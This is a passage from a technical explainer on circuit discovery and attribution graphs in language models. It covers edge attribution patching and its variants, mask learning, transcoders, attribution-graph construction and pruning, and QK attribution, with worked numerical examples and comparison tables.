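where x(u) is the output of u on the original prompt, x′(u) is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and g(v) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v on the original prompt. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The score estimates how far the metric would fall if v received the counterfactual output of u. If u sends the same vector on both prompts, or if the metric doesn't respond to the input of v, the score is zero.

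One forward pass on each prompt supplies all the outputs, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The method takes little compute because many edges use the same differences and gradients. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send outputs and 445 inputs that receive them (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the logits). From one difference for each sending node and one gradient for each input, the program can score every edge by multiplying vectors, without running the model again. It averages the scores over the prompts and keeps the top-ranked edges.

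Syed and colleagues found that, averaged over their tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC and the other existing methods, even though EAP is an approximation. This may be because EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so its ranking doesn't depend on the order of the tests, whereas ACDC can discard an edge because of other edges it removed earlier.

### EAP-IG and saturation

EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge from a gradient. This estimate can be wrong when the change is large, and patching often makes large changes. Suppose an edge supplies a value x, which is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the metric is min(x, 1). Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so its true effect is 1. But the metric is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and EAP would give the edge a score of 2 × 0 = 0 and rank it last. The gradient at the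 counterfactual is 1, so using it instead would give a score of 2 × 1 = 2, which is twice the true effect.

EAP-IG, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka credit to Hanna and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to edges, averaging m gradients taken between the two prompts:

s(u → v) = (x(u) − x′(u)) · (1/m) Σₖ g(v, k), for k = 1 to m,

where g(v, k) is the gradient when the input of v has moved a fraction k/m of the way from its counterfactual value to its original one.

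With five steps in the example, x takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps the score is 0.96, and more steps bring it closer to the true effect of 1.

The amount of extra computation depends on where the program interpolates. Mueller and colleagues describe two versions. One interpolates only the token vectors at the bottom of the model and computes everything above from them, so five steps take about five passes. The other interpolates the activations in each layer separately, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so five steps would take about 60 passes.

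### Correcting for curvature

Another way to improve the estimate is to measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this for patches to single components, such as heads. If patching changes an activation by δ, they estimate the change in the metric as

g · δ + ½ δ · (Hδ),

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second is the correction, and it takes one more backward pass, because a program can compute the vector Hδ without ever building the whole matrix.

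Suppose the metric is x − x²/4, which levels off gradually as x approaches 2. As in the saturation example, it equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Its second derivative is −½ and δ is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−½) × (−2)² = −1, which equals the true change. For min(x, 1), the correction would be zero, because the function is flat around x = 2 and its derivatives there don't reflect the corner at x = 1. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a version that divides the patch into several small steps and corrects each one.

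In these experiments, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to a patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that produced the error, and correcting for it gave worse results than making no correction. This helps explain why earlier local corrections had limited success.

On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 70.1% of the five heads that real activation patching ranked highest. The five-step correction raised this to 83.2%. The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

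| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

On Pythia-410M, patching changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Dividing the patch into five steps prevents the overshoot, but the result is only slightly better than plain attribution patching.

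A high ratio of the correction's size to the original estimate's size is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect on IOI but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The correction moved it up to 12th, and its ratio was 1.32, far above the suggested cutoff of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the cutoff caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

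Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients separately for each head, which would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model. EAP-IG computes all its scores together and uses much less GPU time. The table is therefore good evidence that the correction improves on attribution patching, but it doesn't show that EAP-IG users should switch.

### Learning a mask over the edges

Mueller and colleagues point out that even perfect scores for single edges may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. Mask learning addresses this by training with many edges removed together.

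Each edge gets a mask value α between 0 and 1, and carries the mixture

α · x(u) + (1 − α) · x′(u).

Each edge has a mask value α. At α = 1 the edge works normally, and at α = 0 it carries only the counterfactual activation. Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's weights stay frozen. The training objective rewards preserving the model's predictions and penalizes keeping many edges. After training, the program rounds each α to 0 or 1, and the edges with α = 1 form the circuit.

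A mask value between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, may work well during training, but an edge must be either in the circuit or out of it. One remedy is to draw each mask value at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1, and to train the distribution's parameters. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, describe this design for Node Pruning, which masks whole components. They credit Node Pruning to the same researchers as Edge Pruning (2024), which learns masks for edges.

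Uniform gradient sampling, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduces, keeps a running estimate θ of the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. On each training example it draws α as follows, with w = θ(1 − θ):

- with probability w, any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely
- with probability θ − w/2, exactly 1
- with probability 1 − θ − w/2, exactly 0

Only draws that fall between fully off and fully on supply gradients for updating the edge. They make up 25% of draws at θ = 0.5 and 9% at θ = 0.9. The method therefore concentrates its updates on edges whose status is still uncertain, and tests them while most other edges are fully on or off, as they would be in a finished circuit.

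For IOI, this produced a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the full model. The smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality had about twice as many edges. Training can also set the replacement values along with the masks, using the constant that does the least damage for each component. At 1,000 edges, this gave a divergence 32% lower than counterfactual activations did. But the method needs a lot of memory, and Mueller and colleagues couldn't run it on their larger models.

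Redundant paths remain a problem, because the penalty on size favours dropping one of them.

### Matryoshka Attribution

The penalty creates a practical difficulty too. Its strength determines the size of the circuit, so anyone who wants circuits of several sizes has to train several masks. EAP doesn't have this problem, because its scores rank all the edges and one can cut the list anywhere. Matryoshka Attribution learns such a ranking with a mask. It gives each component a score s, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

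1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 up to one less than the number of components.
2. Set each component's mask to σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose the constant c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model with these masks, and adjust the scores to improve the metric.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows with the budget and their order never changes, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. The budget already fixes the circuit's size, so no size penalty is necessary.

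Arora and colleagues prove that this method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so with n components every mask is k/n. Drawing k at random then amounts to picking a random point on the straight line between the counterfactual and the original activations. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores on average equal those of integrated gradients plus a constant. Further training makes the masks unequal, so the scores can begin to reflect how components work together.

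If k is drawn uniformly, half of the training steps keep more than half of the components, although people usually want much smaller circuits. Drawing k on a logarithmic scale improved the small circuits but made the large ones somewhat worse. The ranking also depends on the metric. Arora and colleagues train the scores to maximize the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components such as the negative name movers. The ranking therefore shows which components support the answer, but it can miss some that the model uses and that work against the answer.

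Training Node Pruning and a similar method separately for each circuit size took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution and gave worse results. Matryoshka Attribution also leads the public leaderboard for Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a near tie with their own method, JuntaLearner, on a combined score. Its rankings for related tasks overlapped. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked highly for addition, subtraction and calculating with months. Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly and differed mainly in how they ranked MLPs.

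All these methods search from scratch for every task. Khadka instead trained a single program by reinforcement learning to prune GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, starting each time from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. The program was then given a new task, in which GPT-2 small must choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Without further training, it found a circuit of 628 edges that reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly. But Khadka acknowledges that searching separately for each task gives smaller circuits with less computation.

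### A direct comparison on IOI

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released CircuitKIT, which provides thirteen methods through one interface. They ran six of the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and counted how many of each method's 15 top-ranked components were among 15 heads from the published circuit. They also measured how much of the logit difference each circuit kept when the rest of the model was patched from the counterfactual prompt, and then when the rest was set to zero. The times include the patching and zeroing tests.

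| Method | Seconds | Published heads found, of 15 | Kept with the rest patched | Kept with the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 66 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 87 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 140 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 3,322 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | 63 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CD-T | 25 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the two prompts. IBCircuit learns a mask. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both through the model. Neither IBCircuit nor CD-T needs counterfactual prompts.

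EAP was 50 times as fast as ACDC, and there is little reason to doubt a gap of that size because ACDC needs so many runs. ACDC's low scores are less informative. It selects edges, with a threshold determining how many, but this comparison required a fixed number of nodes. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to the conversion from edges to nodes, not to the search itself. In Conmy and colleagues' own tests, which compared edges, ACDC recovered the IOI circuit better than the two alternatives they tried.

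EAP-IG found no more of the published heads than EAP, so averaging the gradients did not visibly help on this task. But this was a single run on one small model, and a difference of one head in 15 could easily be chance.

The components CD-T selected kept most of the behaviour in both tests but included none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, and the published circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their search, so a comparison with their circuit can't show whether selecting MLPs was a mistake.

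## How is an attribution graph built from learned features?

Attribution graphs for language models use learned features as nodes. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, and a circuit with a whole MLP as one node can't show what the MLP computed.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three subjects. Texts about dogs activate the first neuron, texts about taxes activate the second, and texts about chess activate both. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but the pair of activations identifies the subject. A text about both dogs and taxes also activates both neurons, so the activations don't distinguish it from one about chess. If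 such texts are rare, the benefit of representing a third subject outweighs the occasional confusion.

Each subject in this example is a direction, a particular combination of activations. A sparse dictionary is a network trained to recover such directions. It has many more units, called features, than its input vector has entries, often 32 times as many or more, and its training lets only a few of them be active at once. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose logits it raises. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention another advantage of features over neurons. A feature is zero on most inputs, whereas a neuron's activation is often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when the neuron is doing anything.

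### How transcoders make the edges linear

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the best-known kind of sparse dictionary, reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. Its features make good nodes, but the edges between them are hard to work out when there is an MLP in between. An SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and one feature influences another through all of them.

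Patching or gradients can measure how much one feature influences another on a single prompt, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the result may not hold for other prompts. For example, if patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, English surnames might activate that later feature too, and the Polish-surname feature might have no effect on it in other prompts.

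They therefore explored the transcoder, which others had proposed but not tested in depth. It reads the input x of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + b′

Here z holds the activations of the features. Feature i has an encoder vector e(i), which is row i of E and determines how strongly the feature responds to x. It also has a decoder vector d(i), which is column i of D and is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimizes

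‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z(i).

The first term rewards accurate imitation, the second discourages activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

The transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, so each feature's ReLU now sits inside its own node. Between the output of one feature and the input of a later one there is only the residual stream, which adds vectors together. At a given token, feature i therefore contributes

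z(i) × (d(i) · e(j))

to the input of a later feature j. If z(i) is 5 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 2. On a prompt where z(i) is only 1, the contribution is 0.4. If an attention head carries the information from another token, its attention weight and its fixed matrix enter the product as well.

The dot product doesn't depend on the prompt, so researchers can study the connections between features without running the model. They can use the same calculation to connect features to tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature from the first MLP of GPT-2 small and computed the dot product of its encoder vector with every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects surnames, mainly Polish ones.

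These fixed weights can also mislead. Millions of features share one residual stream, so every pair has some weight between them, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active on the same token. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of the unrelated connections. An edge in a graph for one prompt largely avoids interference because it connects only features that are active on that prompt.

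Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The difference is too small to favour either kind, but the result suggests that transcoders simplify the graph's edges without making its nodes harder to interpret.

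### Cross-layer transcoders

A separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce long chains of near-duplicate features. In many models, the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so the model has to repeatedly amplify information that later layers use, or newer additions will outweigh it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

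Their cross-layer transcoder can represent such a chain as a single feature. A feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

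ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

- reconstruction: Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over the layers, where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output
- sparsity: λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d(i)‖ × a(i)), summed over all features, where d(i) is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one and c is a constant

Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strongly active feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore mostly reflects how many features are active. Multiplying by the size of the decoder vectors ensures that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the transcoder's activations and enlarging its decoder vectors to match.

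Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. They estimate that training a version with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an open model, would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours.

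On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had length 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. A shorter path isn't necessarily more accurate, though. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other through several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

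### The local replacement model

One could now remove the model's MLPs, put the transcoder in their place and run the result. Small errors build up from layer to layer, however, and even the best version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and then make three changes:

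1. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
2. They freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had in that run.
3. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction, as a constant vector.

If an MLP's output is (2, 1) and the transcoder gives (1.8, 0.7), the constant is (0.2, 0.3). With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and logit of the original run.

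The match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the constants would then contain the MLPs' entire output. More important measures are how much of the MLPs' output the constants supply and whether the replacement responds to changes in the same way as the original.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

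- embedding nodes, one for each token in the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each feature that is active at a given position
- error nodes, which stand for the constants
- logit nodes, for the most likely next tokens

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and logit nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not explain what produces them.

Written out with decoder and encoder vectors, the weight of an edge from feature s to feature t (activation times total path weight) is

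edge(s → t) = a(s) × Σ d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) e(t)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads the stream. The matrix J(ℓ) covers every route from s's position at layer ℓ to t's position. At each layer, a route can stay at its position in the residual stream or move to a later position through an attention head. Moving multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and fixed matrix.

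Suppose feature s is in layer 3 with an activation of 4, and feature t is in layer 5 at the same token. The dot product with t's encoder vector is 0.2 for what s writes to layer 3 and 0.1 for what it writes to layer 4. What s writes to layer 5 doesn't count because it is added after t reads its input. If no attention head carries any of s's output to t, the edge weight is 4 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2. Suppose instead that t is at a later token, and the only route from s to t is through a head in layer 5 with an attention weight of 0.5. If the head's matrix turns what s writes into a vector whose dot product with t's encoder vector is 0.4, the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

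The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that enters its JumpReLU (apart from any constant bias). This follows from linearity, because the feature's input vector is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and its dot product with the encoder vector is the sum of each contribution's dot product with that vector. If the pre-activation is above the threshold, it is also the feature's activation.

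As in the earlier AND example, these weights don't give the effect of removing a node. With a threshold, the effect can exceed the edge's weight. For example, if a feature with a threshold of 1.5 receives 3 from one node and 1 from another, removing the first node lowers the feature's activation from 4 to 0.

A single backward pass that treats the frozen parts and the MLP outputs as constants computes all the edges into one node. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of active features, which grows with the length of the prompt. Because the attention weights are also constants, the graph shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

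### Influence on the output

A feature can matter a great deal without a direct edge to the logit. To include indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same target. With A for the matrix of these shares, the influence through all routes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

CAGE uses the same series to sum the routes in its graphs of generated text. If there are several logit nodes, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

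Consider a graph with an embedding E, a feature F, an error node X and one logit. The logit receives 3 from F and 1 from E, while F receives 3 from E and 1 from X. The shares are:

| Target | from E | from F | from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| Logit | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |

F's only edge goes directly to the logit, so its influence is 0.75. E contributes 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 through F, so its influence is 0.8125. X reaches the logit only through F, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The influences of E and X add up to 1 because every path back from the logit ends at one of them.

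Influence is computed from absolute values, so it measures the size of a node's effect but not its direction, which has to be read from the original edges. If a feature receives 10 from one node and −9 from another, their shares are 0.53 and 0.47, although the first activates the feature and the second suppresses it.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain and how much depends on error nodes.

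- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features, instead of ending at error nodes. In the example, it is 0.8125.
- The completeness score takes, for each node with incoming edges, the share of its input that does not come from error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

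In the example, the logit has a weight of 1, and none of its input comes from an error node. F has a weight of 0.75, and 0.75 of its input comes from E. The completeness score is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.89.

Completeness gives partial credit, whereas replacement counts only paths that are error-free from beginning to end, so the two can differ widely when paths are long. In a chain of four features between a token and the logit, where every feature and the logit receive 10% of their input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. This helps explain why per-layer transcoders, which have longer paths, scored much lower than the cross-layer version on replacement for one prompt (0.37 compared with 0.61) but nearly as high on completeness (0.78 compared with 0.80).

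### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then recomputes influence for the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. The highest-scoring edges are kept until they account for about 98% of the total edge score. With the default settings, about one in 500 edges remains.

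The 80% threshold is better understood as a setting for how much detail to keep, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose it by hand to make the graphs readable. It is not a share of the model's output, because influence can count the same route more than once. In the small example, the influences of E, F and X sum to 1.75 because the route from E through F counts once for E and again for F.

After pruning, the scores treat the missing nodes as errors, so they also show what the pruning costs. These are the results for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

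| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

For long prompts, the program can work backwards from the output, always expanding the most influential nodes found so far and counting the nodes it has not yet expanded as errors. This avoids computing the whole graph only to discard most of it.

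### An acronym and its supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate their method with a made-up organization. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". The model can't have memorized this acronym, so it must have built it from the words in the prompt.

Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into a supernode, a group of nodes that play a similar role on the prompt. An edge between two supernodes combines the shares of input that the target's features receive from the source's features, with more weight on target features that receive most of their input from outside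 their own group.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each, attention heads carry information about the word to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. For example, "Analytics" activates a feature for an A in second place. This feature activates features for words beginning with "DA", which activate features for "DAG", which raise the logit for "DAG". Other features respond to being in the middle of an acronym and to the N already being there, and they also raise this logit.

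The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

They tested these paths by reversing the activations of one supernode at a time while holding the attention weights fixed. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. The effect of a word on its letter is weak evidence, because with attention fixed, an edge already measures one feature's direct contribution to another, so a direct effect is almost certain to appear. The effect on nodes further along the path is more informative, because other parts of the model could have cancelled it.

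Reversing the supernode for a second-place A barely changed the final logit, and it took a multiplier of −5 to produce an effect. This supernode contains only one feature, while the one for a first-place D contains six. A supernode's apparent strength in such a test therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher found and put in it.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand takes an experienced user about two hours per prompt, according to a figure quoted in the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. The program described in a related paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), first keeps only the features that make up 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to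 between 200 and 700. It then groups the remaining features into supernodes.

The simplified diagrams that people read contain even less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize that a prompt is a math problem. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, offers versions of both scores for such diagrams, which count only the influence that flows through the features a user has selected and grouped.

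### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public implementation of the method, with an interface on Neuronpedia that requires no programming. Hanna and Piotrowski developed the library, circuit-tracer, with guidance from two members of the original team. It downloads existing transcoders and so skips training them, which is the compute-intensive part. It then computes the graph, prunes it, displays it and lets the user change feature activations.

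Hanna and colleagues tested the *circuit-tracer* library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its current documentation also lists transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. By default, the library adds logit nodes for the most likely tokens, up to ten, until they cover 95% of the probability, and it limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes. It can build a graph from a single prompt, without a counterfactual prompt or a dataset.

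Hanna and colleagues used the library to check an earlier finding about two-step recall. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph included features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their original strength. The most likely answer changed from Austin (probability 0.44) to Sacramento (0.30), and Austin's probability fell to 0.09.

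The result shows that these features can control which state's capital the model gives. It is weaker evidence about how much of the normal computation passes through them, because features never have activations of −4 times their usual value in a normal run. Ameisen and colleagues also often needed similar multipliers. They suspect that an intervention captures only part of the underlying mechanism, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph.

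### Graphs for other targets and longer texts

The target can also be something other than a logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces back the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream. A model may detect that a quotation is toxic, for example, but still continue with a harmless word, so a graph for that word might not show how the model detected the toxicity.

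They built both kinds of graph for the same prompts in Gemma 2 and removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. Removing the features specific to the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those specific to the logit changed the next token every time but left the probe's average score at 102. The effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the probe lowered its score from 42 to 30 and changed the next token in 25% of cases.

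The number of feature nodes grows with every token, which is a problem for long conversations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn, so that each turn has a fixed number of features per layer. In one example, the model wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (the correct answer is 88). The turn's features included one for wrong answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE's features were only for digits and numerical reasoning.

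Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand to illustrate the contrast. Averaging also loses detail about individual tokens. The new features reconstruct the average of a turn well, with an error of 0.10 on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For individual tokens, the error is 1.80, worse than predicting zero. A graph of turns can therefore connect the general character of one message to that of another, but it can't trace an answer back to a particular word.

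## Can an attribution graph explain why the model attended where it did?

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they don't explain why each head attended where it did. This hardly matters on some prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the graph essentially useless on many others, where the main computation was choosing where to attend.

In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to features that promote "Sally" at the end, and to the logit. This shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The mechanism is probably induction, in which an attention head attends to the word that came after the previous "Aunt". Researchers had already traced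 induction in tiny attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards here.

The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognized the right option. Ameisen and colleagues found by hand three features that seemed to mark correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. But the features probably act by drawing attention to the right option, and a graph with frozen attention has no edges to show that.

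Freezing attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, builds its graphs this way.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an extension that addresses this problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call it QK attribution, after the query (Q) and the key (K). A head's score for a position is the dot product of the query vector and that position's key vector. Each vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its own position. If a sparse dictionary expresses both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

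score = Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i) × b(j) × w(i, j) + other terms

Here a(i) is the activation of feature i at the query position, b(j) is the activation of feature j at the key position, and w(i, j) is a weight for that pair in that head. The other terms come from constant biases and from whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar formula and treats the pair weights as a description of what a head could respond to, before any prompt supplies the activations. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, in which case the pair weight depends on the positions too.)

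Suppose two query features and two key features are active, and ignore the other terms. The query features have activations of 2 and 1, and the key features have activations of 3 and 1. The first query feature has pair weights of 0.5 and 0 with the two key features, in order, and the second has pair weights of 0.1 and −1.

| | Key feature 1 (activation 3) | Key feature 2 (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
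| Query feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 |

The score is 3 + 0 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.3. One pair contributes 3, and another lowers the score by 1. Removing either feature in a pair removes the pair's whole term, as with the inputs to an AND, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between the two features. The result is therefore a list of pairs instead of ordinary edges from single features.

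### Which heads carry an edge

A list of pairs explains one head's score for one position, so explaining an edge requires first knowing which heads carried it. This is hard to work out in a transcoder graph because an edge may combine many routes. With 12 heads per layer, information can pass each layer in 13 ways, either through one of the heads or along the residual stream. That makes 2,197 routes across three layers and about 138 billion across ten, not counting the positions a route might visit. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

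Kamath and colleagues avoid it by putting features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through a chain of heads. They considered three kinds of dictionary:

- multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer and move each feature with a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns
- sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of each attention layer, used alongside transcoders
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer

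They chose the third because with the other two, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. But with the third, edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

An edge between neighbouring layers is then a sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a residual part, and the attention part is a sum over heads. The contribution of one head, called its head loading, is

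a(s) × a(t) × (v(t) · W v(s)) × A,

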